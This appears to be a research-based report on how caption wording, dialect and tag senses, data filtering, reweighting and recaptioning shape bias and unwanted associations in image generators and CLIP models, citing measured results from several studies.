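The drop tends to be larger for dialects with rarer words, although five dialects are too few to establish a precise relationship. Zhou and colleagues say that words with a rate of 0.00 never appear in their dialect sense, but this rate is a rounded average from sample captions, so it could miss a few uses among 2 billion pairs.

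OpenAI's gpt-image-1, the newest image generator in the test, lost 19 percent on short prompts but 11 percent on longer ones, where context helps. Dialect grammar caused drops of only about 1 percent in the three models tested. Using a language model to translate the prompt into standard English helped only slightly, partly because the translator made the same kind of mistake. In Singapore, "blur" can mean confused, but the translator turned a student "feeling blur" into "a blurry guy".

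#### Teaching a model the second sense

Zhou and colleagues also retrained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 so that each dialect prompt had nearly the same embedding as its standard equivalent. The average score on dialect prompts rose from 57.8 to 78.0. But the score on prompts that used the same words in their standard sense fell from 72.8 to 46.3, because the new meaning had largely replaced the old one.

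They then added two more training goals. One kept the embeddings of prompts that used the standard sense close to their original values, and the other did something similar for ordinary captions. With both, the dialect score was 77.7 and the standard-sense score recovered to 71.2. So an encoder can represent both senses if its training includes clear examples of each. But the method needs a list of word pairs, so it doesn't help with words that aren't on the list.

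### Tags with a technical meaning

CLIP's text encoder splits digits from letters, so the illustration-board tag "1girl" becomes "1" followed by "girl". Training captions that contain the tag therefore also affect what the model learns about the everyday word "girl". Since boards use the tag for grown women as well as children, the model comes to associate "girl" with adult bodies and with the clothing and poses common in the drawings.

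Word use on other sites can also affect what an image-board tag produces. A user who types "1girl" to get a single female character may get a child without asking for one, because of how other sites use "girl". "Solo" has a similar problem because it means one character on an image board, an unaccompanied musician on a concert page and a genre on adult sites.

This account is an inference from how the tags and the encoder work, not a measured effect. A tester could check it safely by requesting fully clothed portraits with "1girl" and with "one woman", then comparing the apparent ages. If the generator was trained on a tagged collection, the tester should also try the tag in a full list of tags, because the surrounding words could change how the model interprets it.

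### Slang, reclaimed words and other languages

There is little evidence on how image models handle slang. DialectGen covers everyday regional vocabulary but excludes potentially derogatory words, so its results don't show what happens to slurs that a community has reclaimed and now uses with pride or affection.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that language models judging reclaimed slurs in text tended to treat the writer as an outsider. The mismatch was largest for the n-word when the writer was supposed to be a member of the group. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) includes a version of its test in which the model is instructed to treat the writer as a member of the community. Neither study tested captions or images, but a scraped caption comes with no such information about its writer. A filter that judges captions by their text could therefore remove a community's own pictures and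 keep few examples of the friendly sense.

Hashtags are even harder to interpret because people often add popular ones to attract viewers, regardless of what the picture shows. An auditor should count them separately from words in sentences.

Most of the tests described here used English prompts, so they are a poor guide to other languages. Pooling can also happen between languages. "Chat" means a conversation in English and a cat in French, and a one-word caption may give software too little text to identify the language. An audit in another language needs speakers who know how different sites use each word. A translated English word list isn't enough, since the translation may be neutral where the original is an insult, or the reverse.

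### Auditing and probing a word with two senses

Suppose bakers call a braided loaf a "pindle" and kite-fliers use the same invented word for a small kite. An auditor finds 12,000 captions containing it and reads 200 at random. Twenty are about people named Pindle, so roughly 10,800 of the 12,000 captions use the word in one of its two senses.

Next, the auditor sorts the "pindle" captions by source. Bakery and recipe sites supply 90 percent and kite sites 10 percent. People who can't see the captions then label a sample of the pictures. They find a kite in 95 percent of those from kite sites and in none of those from bakery and recipe sites, so 9.5 percent of all "pindle" pictures show a kite. If kites appear in 0.1 percent of the whole dataset, a "pindle" picture is 95 times as likely to show a kite as the average picture, even though 90 percent of the word's uses are about bread. The auditor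 should report both the 95-fold difference and the 90 percent share, because either figure alone would be misleading.

The tester then generates 400 images for each of four prompts.

| Prompt | Expected result if the model has learned both senses |
|---|---|
| "a pindle" | Mostly loaves, with kites in about 7 to 12 percent |
| "a pindle on a kitchen table" | Loaves, with almost no kites |
| "a pindle over a beach" | Mostly kites |
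| "a braided loaf on a beach" | Loaves, with few kites |

The range in the first row allows for chance and assumes that the model reproduces its training data. For the third prompt, suppose "beach" appears in 20 percent of the kite captions and 0.1 percent of the bakery captions. Kite sites then supply 96 percent of the captions with both words, and about 91 percent of the pictures should show a kite. A loaf floating above the sand would mean that the other sense had overridden the local one, as it did with "whip". Kites in the kitchen would mean that the kite sense was appearing where the context ruled it out.

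The fourth prompt is a control. If it also produces kites, they come from the model's idea of a beach and not from "pindle".

To check whether the captions caused the second sense, the tester could replace "pindle" with "small kite" in the kite sites' captions and retrain the model on the same pictures. Kites should then almost disappear from the results for "a pindle". If they don't, the model may have picked up the kite sense from a pretrained text encoder that had already learned it.

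## Filtering and rebalancing the data

A developer who finds an unwanted association in a dataset can drop the image-caption pairs responsible, give them less weight in training, or tag them. In the earlier pooling example, specialist sites supplied a fifth of a word's captions, and 22 percent of the word's pictures showed the feature. Dropping three quarters of the specialist pairs lowers that rate to 10 percent. Keeping all the specialist pairs but giving each a quarter of the normal weight has the same effect on the average.

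Tagging keeps every picture and doesn't change its weight in training. The developer adds a label to each caption, such as the kind of site it came from, so that the model can learn the two uses of the word separately. Desai and colleagues did this with subreddit names, but their model wrote captions, so the experiment doesn't show how well tags work in an image generator.

All three methods depend on finding the right pairs, and a filter can look for them in the captions, the images or both.

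### Why caption filters miss so much

A caption filter is quick to run, but captioning habits cause two kinds of mistake. A filter meant to remove pictures of children, for example, misses those whose captions leave out the obvious, such as a photograph of a family with small children captioned "Christmas at the lake". It also removes pictures whose captions use a word loosely, such as a dog called "baby" or a grown woman called "girl". A longer word list catches more of the pictures the filter would miss, but it also removes more pictures by mistake.

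*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 ways to find pictures of children, which a developer might remove to keep them apart from adult sexual content. The longest word list had 556 entries, including "munchkin", emojis and common misspellings. One version also matched letters inside longer words, so it flagged "celebration" because it contains "brat". DeepSeek-V3, a language model that read the captions, found more children than any of the word lists.

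The researchers used two sets of pictures that had been checked by hand for children. One had about 10,000 pictures of people from CC3M, the *Conceptual Captions* dataset. The other had about 2,000 from LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M in which every picture shows a face. The table gives the method that found the most children in each category. The last two columns apply that method's rates to a million pictures with the same share of children as the sample (16.9 percent for CC3M and 11.9 percent for LAION-Face).

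| Dataset and filter | Children found (%) | Other pictures wrongly flagged (%) | Pictures of children missed, per million | Other pictures lost, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M, captions | 58.8 | 5.9 | 69,000 | 49,000 |
| CC3M, images | 87.9 | 10.9 | 20,000 | 91,000 |
| CC3M, both | 93.9 | 35.0 | 10,000 | 291,000 |
| LAION-Face, captions | 67.5 | 7.0 | 39,000 | 62,000 |
| LAION-Face, images | 86.1 | 7.1 | 17,000 | 63,000 |
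| LAION-Face, both | 92.4 | 13.3 | 9,000 | 117,000 |

Filtering by captions alone missed about a third of the children in LAION-Face and two fifths of those in CC3M. Adding captions to an image filter caught more children but also removed more pictures without children, about 20 for every extra picture of a child in CC3M and about seven in LAION-Face. Much of this difference is probably because the CC3M filter included the 556-word list, which also matched inside longer words, while the LAION-Face filter used DeepSeek-V3 to read the captions.

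Even a small miss rate leaves many pictures in a large dataset. About 7 percent of CC3M images show a child. At that rate, a dataset of 2 billion images would include 140 million pictures of children, and a filter that found 93.9 percent of them would miss about 8.5 million. The best method can also require too much computation. For the 34 million pictures in LAION-Face, Creţu and colleagues settled for one that found 87.3 percent of the children. It took nine days on eight powerful graphics processors and left an estimated 519,000 pictures of children in the dataset.

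They conclude that filtering out children offers limited protection against deliberate misuse of a closed model and none once a model's weights are public.

### Damage to related concepts

Filtering out one concept also removes whatever tends to appear in the same pictures. To measure this loss, Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets. They prompted each model 50 times with "woman", "mother" and "playground", and had people judge the images.

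The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing a playground, but the filtered CC3M model did not. The researchers suggest that the filter removed nearly all the playground pictures from LAION-Face, because every picture in that dataset contains a face and most of the faces in playgrounds are children's. CC3M has many pictures without people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained.

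Filtering didn't make it harder for the model to draw women, and it sometimes made it easier to draw mothers, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers had fewer children in them. But the mothers looked older with both datasets, and with LAION-Face, both "woman" and "mother" also produced more paintings and other stylised pictures. So filtering changed the kinds of images the model associated with these words, even where it could still draw them.

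The filter had removed about 27 percent of each dataset, much of it by mistake, so the researchers repeated the test with filters that made fewer false detections. With LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older, and pictures of women were no longer significantly more stylised. With CC3M, however, the new filter led to fewer playgrounds and more stylised mothers than no filter, so a more precise filter evidently doesn't guarantee less damage. A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed in most tests, so a developer who checked only that measure would have missed these effects.

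#### A filter for sexual images that removed more women than men

Filtering images can also change how often words appear in the captions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual images before training its 2022 image generator. The filter used only the images, but it reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and "man" by only 6 percent. For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data generated more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data generated almost exclusively men.

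OpenAI suggests two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the filter itself may have been biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* also mentions biases that a filtering classifier may have learned during training. Díaz and colleagues warned that the same kind of loss can affect identity terms.

OpenAI had set the filter to catch nearly all the bad images, accepting many false detections. It removed roughly 5 percent of the dataset, mostly images that did not break the company's rules. A developer can learn little about what was lost from the share of data kept, even when that share is high, as in *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), where a strict limit on LAION's NSFW score kept over 90 percent of one LAION subset. Counting words such as "woman", "mother" and "lesbian" in the captions before and after filtering is a better check, and OpenAI's count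 took only a few minutes for hundreds of millions of captions.

### Whose pictures a CLIP filter drops

LAION and DataComp used CLIP to remove image-caption pairs that didn't match, but this filter also drops some groups more than others. Hong and colleagues applied it to a 12.8-million-pair version of CommonPool, keeping the 30 percent of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp did.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" passed the CLIP filter less often than captions with other identity words. Filters for offensive text often show the same pattern, but CLIP was not trained to detect offensive text. English captions passed 48 percent of the time, the highest rate of any common language, followed by captions in Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French. Captions from websites with Western country domains also passed more often than those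 from most other sites.

The researchers then used face-analysis software on a sample of the images and found about 11,000 that showed a single face. Filtering raised the number of male faces per 100 female faces from 142 to 164. Among children and teenagers, girls were more common than boys and passed the filter more often, while from the twenties upwards, men were more common than women and passed more often.

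Hong and colleagues use the term exclusion amplification for a filter's removal of a larger share of groups that are already rare. Their figures for race fit this pattern less well. White faces made up about two thirds of the sample, but they passed the filter less often than Black or Latino faces. Asian faces passed least often.

The filter can also strengthen associations between words. Captions containing "queen" or "girl" passed more often when they also had a word for women, while captions containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they also had a word for men. The result for "person" resembles CLIP's tendency to match neutral labels to men. Developers who filter with CLIP can pass its associations on to a new dataset before they train a model on it.

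Differences in sites' alt text may explain some of these gaps, but the filtered dataset is skewed either way. Sexual text also still needs a separate check, because the filter doesn't remove all of it. Only 11 of the 211 explicit captions in Hong and colleagues' sample passed the filter, a much lower rate than average, but this still implies 250,000 to 450,000 explicit captions in the full filtered dataset.

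### What models still produce after filtering

Stable Diffusion allows a rough comparison of training with and without filtering. Its developers trained version 1.5 without removing sexual images, then filtered some adult content from the training data for version 2.1. They haven't disclosed the training data for the later XL version. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave all three versions 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images and generated 10 images per prompt. A safety checker flagged 20.9 percent of the images from version 1.5, 14.4 percent from 2.1 and 11.3 percent from XL.

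Gender bias increased over the same period. Version 1.5 drew only one gender for two of ten occupations, and XL did so for eight. This would fit a filter that removes more women than men. But the versions also differ in their text encoders, and XL has a much larger image network, so the comparison can't show that filtering caused either change. Also, 400 of the prompts came from collections in which the original image had already been flagged. If early versions of Stable Diffusion made those images, the test was biased against version 1.5.

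#### Changing only the share of unsafe images

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of filtering by training the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, including violence, weapons, hate and sexual content. They tested each model with 9,000 prompts designed to produce unsafe images and 1,000 ordinary prompts.

| Unsafe images in training (%) | Unsafe images generated (%) |
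|---|---|
| 0 | 16.6 |
| 1.2 | 20.6 |
| 5.0 | 25.5 |
| 9.6 | 26.4 |

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. Putting the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million instead of 8 million raised the rate from 20.6 to 26.2 percent. Filtering had no measurable effect on general image quality.

Removing every image that the labelling model flagged still left a rate of 16.6 percent. Filter errors explain only part of this, because the rate was still 13.6 percent after the researchers removed every image that any of four safety classifiers flagged. Replacing the text encoder with one designed to be safer lowered the rate to 9.6 percent. Friedrich and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the generator's ability to combine harmless concepts into unsafe pictures.

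For ordinary prompts, all the models produced about 1 percent unsafe images, whatever their training data, so filtering seemed to do little about sexual content that nobody asked for. This may not hold for models trained on scraped alt text. The training pictures here were synthetic, and AI models had written or expanded most of their captions, so the captions were less likely to use words the way adult sites do.

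#### A model trained only on images marked safe

In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that described people's appearance without asking for anything sexual, such as "a woman with narrow lips". They generated images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and F-Lite, which Freepik had trained on about 80 million images marked as safe. Sixty social media users in Britain rated 1,200 of the images on a six-point scale from safe to not safe for work, with three people rating each image.

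About 22 percent of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale. This figure combines the two models, so it isn't F-Lite's own rate. However, the researchers found no significant difference between the models, and their examples include nudity from both. Training only on images marked safe therefore didn't prevent sexualised output.

The labels are one possible reason. Dinkar and colleagues note that little is known about their quality, and a label that allows swimwear and underwear could leave many suggestive pictures in the data. Prompts with traits that a language model classed as negative, such as frizzy hair, also received higher ratings than neutral prompts. A nudity filter wouldn't necessarily remove whatever links those traits to sexualised pictures.

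### Reweighting a word and a feature

Filtering works best when the unwanted pictures have no place in the dataset. It is a poor answer to a link between "nurse" and women, because the developer wants to keep both. Rebalancing aims to make the word and the feature statistically independent, so that women are as common with the word as without it. Each pair gets the weight

w = P(word) × P(feature) / P(word, feature)

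where P(word, feature) is the share of pairs that have both. For pairs that lack the word or the feature, the formula uses the share that lacks it instead.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pictures of people, half of them women, and 1,000 of the captions say "nurse".

| Pairs | Count | Count if independent | Weight | Pairs kept if the developer only drops pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nurse", woman | 800 | 500 | 0.625 | 200 |
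| "Nurse", man | 200 | 500 | 2.5 | 200 |
| No "nurse", woman | 4,200 | 4,500 | 1.07 | 4,200 |
| No "nurse", man | 4,800 | 4,500 | 0.94 | 4,200 |

With these weights, women make up half of the nurses and half of everyone else, and the word "nurse" is as common as before. Dropping pictures instead also makes the word independent of gender. This keeps 8,800 of the 10,000 pairs but only 400 of the 1,000 nurses, so the model has fewer examples of nurses to learn from.

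When one combination is very rare, weighting may lead the model to copy the few pictures that show it. If this dataset had only five male nurses, each would need a weight of about 100, which is much like showing the same picture 100 times in training. OpenAI found that the pictures its early models copied outright all had many near-duplicates in the training data. A developer can cap the weights, but some of the association will then remain.

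The calculation also assumes that each picture belongs in one cell of the table. Girrbach and colleagues found that 17 percent of the LAION-400M images with people show both men and women. When such an image has the word "nurse" in its caption, it may not be clear which person is the nurse.

#### Undoing the side effects of a filter

OpenAI used weights more narrowly with DALL·E 2, to make the filtered data resemble the unfiltered data again. It trained a classifier to predict which of the two datasets an image came from. If the classifier gives an image an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier so that it would pick up broad categories the filter had thinned out, since a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule.

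After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1 percent of their original values, and the model's output was much closer to the unfiltered model's. This method needs no list of words or groups, but it can only restore the balance of the original data, so the bias toward male chief executives remains.

### How well rebalancing works

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested the stronger goal of independence by training more than 150 CLIP-style models, most of them on 1 billion pairs. They labelled gender and occupation separately in the images and the captions, then chose a subset of the data in which the two were nearly uncorrelated. In symbols, they looked for weights q, between 0 and 1, for which

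|E[q × (s − π) × y]| ≤ ε and |E[q × (s − π)]| ≤ ε

Here E is the average over the dataset, s is 1 if the pair shows a given group and 0 otherwise, and y is the same indicator for an occupation. π is the group's target share, and ε is a small tolerance. The first condition balances the group within each occupation, and the second balances it in the whole dataset. It was possible to meet both conditions while keeping about 90 percent of the data.

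The researchers showed one larger model a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

| Test pictures | Original data | Rebalanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
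| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Rebalancing reduced the largest gap by between 12 and 28 percent, but most of the gap remained. On FairFace, the model chose one gender about 65 percent of the time, down from about 69 percent.

Indirect associations may explain part of the remaining bias. A model can link pilots to men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery appears with men elsewhere in the data. The researchers tried to break such links by also balancing gender against related things, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced the models' overall tendency to favour one gender in pictures with no evidence of gender. But it left stronger links between gender and occupations than balancing occupations alone did, probably because no subset of the data could satisfy so many conditions at once.

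Switching to balanced data for the last tenth of training corrected much of the model's general tendency to favour one gender, but links between gender and occupations changed only gradually, in proportion to how long the model had trained on balanced data. A developer who wants to weaken a specific association should therefore rebalance the data before training begins.

Rebalancing removed more pictures with people than without, which helped the models classify objects but made them worse at matching captions to pictures. But the larger model, which used cleaner data and a newer training method, improved at both tasks, and its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0 to 77.5 percent. Rebalancing didn't significantly affect the models' ability to tell men from women.

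These experiments tested models that match images with text, so they don't show how much an image generator would improve. A generator's default also depends on which details the captions omit. In the reweighted nurse example, men and women each count as 500 nurses. If 40 percent of the captions for male nurses say "male" and none of those for women say "female", the captions that just say "nurse" still count as 500 women and 300 men, or 62.5 percent women. To correct the default, the developer would have to balance those captions separately or change their wording.

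## Recaptioning: replacing web text with written descriptions

Recaptioning means replacing or supplementing scraped captions with model-written descriptions. It keeps every picture, so it avoids the loss of related concepts that filtering can cause. Most developers recaption because image generators follow prompts better after training on detailed descriptions, and the evidence for this benefit is strong. There is much less evidence that recaptioning weakens unwanted associations, and there is some evidence against it.

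### One caption, three repairs

Suppose a dog owner's website has a picture of a brown puppy on a steel table and a woman in blue scrubs, with the alt text "Our baby with the lady vet". Pooling, omission and marking all affect this caption, and each needs a different edit.

| Cause | Problem | Rewritten caption |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | "Baby" means a dog here and a human infant on most other sites | "Our puppy with the lady vet" |
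| Omission | The caption leaves out the fur colour, the table and the scrubs | "Our baby, who has brown fur, on a steel table with the lady vet in blue scrubs" |
| Marking | The owner probably wouldn't have written "man vet" | "Our baby with the vet" |

A full description, such as "A brown puppy stands on a steel table next to a vet in blue scrubs", makes all three edits. But marking is a difference in how captions describe two groups, so editing one caption can't remove it. If the captioner (the model that writes the descriptions) never mentions a vet's gender, the model in training has no gender words for separating gender from the job. If the captioner always mentions it, hardly any captions will contain "vet" without a gender word, which is how users type it.

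A better rule would mention gender in the same fraction of each group's captions, such as half. In the marking formula, a then equals b, so the default group makes up the same share of the bare captions as of the pictures.

### Choosing a captioner and writing its instructions

Resemblance to captions that people wrote is a poor guide to how useful a captioner's output is for training, although developers often rank captioners by it. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* compares the captioner BLIP2 before and after extra training on MS-COCO's captions. This raised its score on a standard captioning test from 80.6 to 119.7. But a CLIP model trained on the new captions classified 22.7 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 28.1 percent for one trained on the earlier captions. The new captions were more alike, with 1.97 million different three-word sequences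 per million captions instead of 2.72 million.

A more reliable method is to train a small model on each captioner's output and compare the results. *MONET* compared captioners by the quality of the images that diffusion models generated after training. A developer who wants to repair an association should also try each captioner on the affected pictures, because a good average score can hide errors about one group.

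A captioner's instructions mainly control how much it leaves out. In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) recaptioned the 1.3 billion images in DataComp-1B and told their captioner to be "as descriptive as possible". The average caption grew from about 10 words to 49.

OpenAI used examples instead of instructions to train captioners for its 2023 image generator, DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues trained one captioner on captions that named only the main subject and another on captions that also covered the background, style, colours and any visible text. For a picture whose alt text was an advertisement for a plumbing shop, the first captioner produced "a white modern bathtub sits on a wooden floor". The second captioner's description also mentioned a wooden wall, three hanging lights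 and a potted plant.

Asking the captioner for detail addresses omission but not marking, because the request doesn't specify when to mention someone's gender or ethnicity. To address marking, the instructions need a rule for each attribute that applies equally to every group. They also need to call for ordinary words for what is visible, which addresses pooling.

### Showing the captioner the alt text

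A captioner that receives only the picture can't copy a site's special vocabulary, but it also can't supply most names. In *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance*, Stone, Soltau and colleagues (2024) also gave their captioner the alt text and the page title. For a picture of carved columns in India, the new caption kept the name of the Pampa shrine in Hampi and added a description of the stonework.

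They also trained CLIP-style models on 100 million captions written with or without this information, then tested how often the models ranked the right picture first for a given caption. Including the information raised that rate from 31.5 to 39.2 percent on MS-COCO's short captions, but only from 89.3 to 90.3 percent on DOCCI's long, detailed descriptions.

In *Altogether*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) recaption images by revising their existing alt text, arguing that whoever posted a picture probably knows best what it shows. When one alt text read "common iguana, 06/01/2004", human editors kept "iguana", dropped the date and added the animal's colours and the branch it was climbing. The researchers had people revise captions for 23,000 images this way, then trained a captioner to do the same.

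A test on 500 Wikipedia images compared the noun phrases in the captioner's captions with those in human revisions. The captioner had an F1 score of 25.2 with the alt text and 19.2 without it, while GPT-4o, which received only the picture, scored 5.0. The human revisions also started from the alt text, so the test favours captioners that keep the alt text's wording.

Revising alt text can also carry its errors into the new caption. When Xu and colleagues gave their captioner alt text from a random other image, its captions matched the pictures less well than when it had no alt text (a CLIP score of 29.4 instead of 32.4). A site-specific word may be harder to catch than text about the wrong picture. A captioner given "our baby" with a picture of a puppy could reasonably keep the phrase, because the owner meant the puppy.

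#### Keeping, refining or replacing each caption

*Nucleus-Image* (2026) describes a pipeline that chooses between these approaches for each picture. Nucleus AI, which built this openly released generator, scored how well the alt text matched the image. It kept the text if the score was above 0.65, had a captioner improve it if the score was between 0.30 and 0.65, and replaced it if the score was below 0.30. The company checked these thresholds against image-text pairs that people had labelled. Other developers can't simply copy the thresholds, because the scale is unclear. LAION's cut-off for English captions was 0.28, so 0.65 probably belongs to a different scale.

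A rule like this finds captions that don't fit their pictures, but it can miss captions that cause entanglement. If CLIP has already learned an adult site's sense of a word, a caption that uses the word that way can score highly and be kept. A developer repairing a known association should therefore rewrite every caption that contains the word, whatever its score.

### Generating and checking the captions

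Captioning a large dataset can take more computation than training a model on it. *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* estimates that BLIP2 needed 4,740 hours of processor time to caption 1.28 billion pictures, about five times as long as one CLIP training run on them. However, the developer only has to caption the pictures once and can reuse the captions for other models.

Many developers now generate several captions for each picture. Nucleus AI used short, medium and detailed versions, and recorded where each caption came from. *i1* generated five captions per image and found that this improved the model, especially with fewer images.

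The developer should then check a sample. Automatic scores can be misleading. Li and colleagues compared old and new captions for 180,000 pictures. An ordinary CLIP model gave them nearly equal scores, at 50.43 and 49.57. A version of CLIP adapted to long text scored the new ones much higher, by 89.91 to 10.09. The researchers attribute the difference to ordinary CLIP's training on short captions, but a model adapted to long text may also give captions higher scores just for being long.

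Neither score would show whether the captioner had called a woman a man or replaced a place name with "a building". People need to check for those errors in separate samples for each affected group and type of site.

### Mixing new captions with old ones

An image generator can learn a captioner's habits as well as its descriptions. If every training caption begins with "a" or ends with a full stop, the generator may do worse on prompts that don't. Betker and colleagues therefore mixed in some original captions, choosing at random between the original and new caption each time a picture came up in training. They tried 65, 80, 90 and 95 percent new captions. Higher shares worked better, and DALL-E 3 used 95 percent.

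CLIP needs far more of the original text. Li and colleagues trained CLIP models on different mixes of captions for DataComp-1B. The last column shows how often a model ranked the right picture first when searching with an MS-COCO caption.

| Original captions (%) | ImageNet photographs classified correctly (%) | Right picture ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 58.4 | 40.5 |
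| 50 | 67.2 | 42.7 |
| 80 | 69.2 | 42.2 |
| 100 | 69.7 | 37.7 |

They chose 80 percent original captions for most of their later models. Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion, using 15 percent new captions for CLIP and 100 percent for image generation.

These mixes optimise performance, and they can leave an unwanted association almost intact. In the earlier pooling example, general sites supplied 80,000 pictures for a word, of which 4,000 showed a certain feature. Specialist sites supplied 20,000, of which 18,000 showed it. Suppose the captioner still uses the word for all the general pictures but never for the specialist ones. If a share m of the original captions remains, the word's pictures show the feature at a rate of

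(4,000 + 18,000m) / (80,000 + 20,000m)

Without recaptioning, the rate is 22 percent. DALL-E 3's mix (m = 0.05) would lower it to 6 percent, while the mix Li and colleagues chose for CLIP (m = 0.8) would lower it only to 19 percent.

The result is worse if the captioner never uses the word, which is likely for nationalities and sexual orientations because they usually aren't visible. The word then appears only in the original captions that remain, so recaptioning makes it rarer, but the feature's rate stays at 22 percent whatever the mix of original and new captions. To avoid this, the developer can drop the original captions from the specialist sites and keep those from the general sites, where people use the word in its ordinary sense.

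### Gains in following prompts

Betker and colleagues trained three identical image generators on the same pictures with different captions. The first used only the original captions, the second used 95 percent short new captions, and the third used 95 percent long new captions. The researchers generated 50,000 images with each model and used CLIP to measure how well the images matched the prompts. Images from both models trained on new captions matched slightly better than the first model's when the prompts were ordinary captions, and much better when they were long descriptions. The researchers concluded that new captions have no downside for training image generators.

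Li and colleagues found a possible downside with a second measure, Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated images with those of real photographs. Lower FID is better. They used MS-COCO's captions as short prompts and their captioner's versions as long ones.

| Original captions in training (%) | Match with short prompts | FID, short prompts | Match with long prompts | FID, long prompts |
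|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.2 | 37.6 | 32.5 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 29.3 | 35.3 | 31.9 | 30.2 |
| 75 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 31.2 | 32.7 |
| 100 | 28.9 | 32.5 | 29.3 | 36.2 |

A model trained only on new captions was clearly better with long prompts than one trained only on the original captions. With short prompts, its images matched the text about as well as the other model's, but as a group they looked less like real photographs. A developer who tested only long prompts would miss this loss of realism.

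How much recaptioning helps CLIP depends on the task and on how good the original captions were. Stone and colleagues trained two models on the same pictures, one with alt text and one with new captions. The model trained on new captions was more accurate at finding pictures from DOCCI's long descriptions (75.6 percent versus 53.5 percent), but slightly less accurate with MS-COCO's short captions (46.5 percent versus 47.8 percent).

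*Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning* reports that generated captions improve ImageNet classification only slightly when the dataset is large. With 1.28 billion candidate pairs, adding BLIP2's captions to the best filtered web captions raised accuracy from 63.1 to 64.3 percent. In a test on LAION images, where CLIP filtering had already removed the worst alt text, web and generated captions performed about equally after further filtering. Generated captions may help less as a dataset grows because they repeat the same words and phrases, while web writers continue to supply new ones.

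### Evidence that associations weakened

These experiments measured how well models match pictures with text. They didn't count features that nobody requested, such as a gender that appears when the prompt names only a job. A model can get much better at drawing "a female mechanic" and still draw a man when asked for just "a mechanic".

The best evidence of weaker bias comes from the gender recognition test in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*. CLIP trained on web captions recognised White men as men far more often than it recognised White women as women. Training on a mix of web and BLIP2 captions almost closed that gap, with accuracy of 75.0 percent for men and 74.8 percent for women. For Black faces, the gap only narrowed from 73 percentage points to 58, with accuracy of 90.5 percent for men and 32.9 percent for women, so the model still usually labelled Black women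 as men. BLIP2 may have made the same mistake in its captions, but the researchers didn't test this.

The experiment by Brack and colleagues is less encouraging, because their models drew men more often after training on generated descriptions than after training on alt text. The share of men they drew was close to the share in the training images, so accurate captions may help a model reproduce an imbalance in the images, such as a shortage of female mechanics, which recaptioning can't correct.

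The masked-colour experiment is a better reason for optimism. It suggests that detailed captions should help a model draw an uncommon combination when a user asks for it, even if the default stays the same. No comparable experiment has tested whether recaptioning weakens the link between sexual content and age words or ethnic labels.

### What captioners get wrong

#### Gender and invented objects

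Longer descriptions give a captioner more chances to make things up. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compares MS-COCO's human captions with three sets of richer captions for the same pictures. ShareGPT4V's captions come from a version of GPT-4 that can process images. FuseCap and CapsFusion use ChatGPT to combine the original caption with the output of other vision models.

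| Captions | Average length in tokens | Wrong gender (%) | Captions with an invented object (%) | Invented objects among all objects mentioned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-COCO | 11.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CapsFusion | 16.9 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| FuseCap | 39.8 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166.1 | 2.5 | 20.7 | 5.7 |

MS-COCO probably has zeros because its human captions served as the reference, so the zeros don't prove that people made no mistakes. Caption length explains part of the fourth column. A ShareGPT4V caption was about six times as likely as a CapsFusion caption to contain an invented object, but each object it mentioned was only about two and a half times as likely to be invented. The test covered 80 types of object, so it would miss an invented mood, relationship or place.

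Hirota and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a person's gender from the captions. It did better with the richer captions, and they interpret this as a sign of stereotypes. But a caption that accurately describes someone's clothes would also make guessing easier, so this measure doesn't distinguish stereotypes from correct detail.

Another result looks more like marking. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned a visible handbag more often in pictures of men than in pictures of women, while the human captions showed almost no difference. Like people, a captioning model can evidently mention an object more or less often depending on what else is in the picture.

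These errors can pass to the next model. After training on ShareGPT4V's captions, a captioner invented at least one object in 21.5 percent of its captions, compared with 4.7 percent after training on MS-COCO's. The study left out scraped alt text because its low quality would have made the results less reliable. It therefore shows that enriching careful human captions can lead a captioner to invent more objects, but not that recaptioning makes a web dataset more biased overall.

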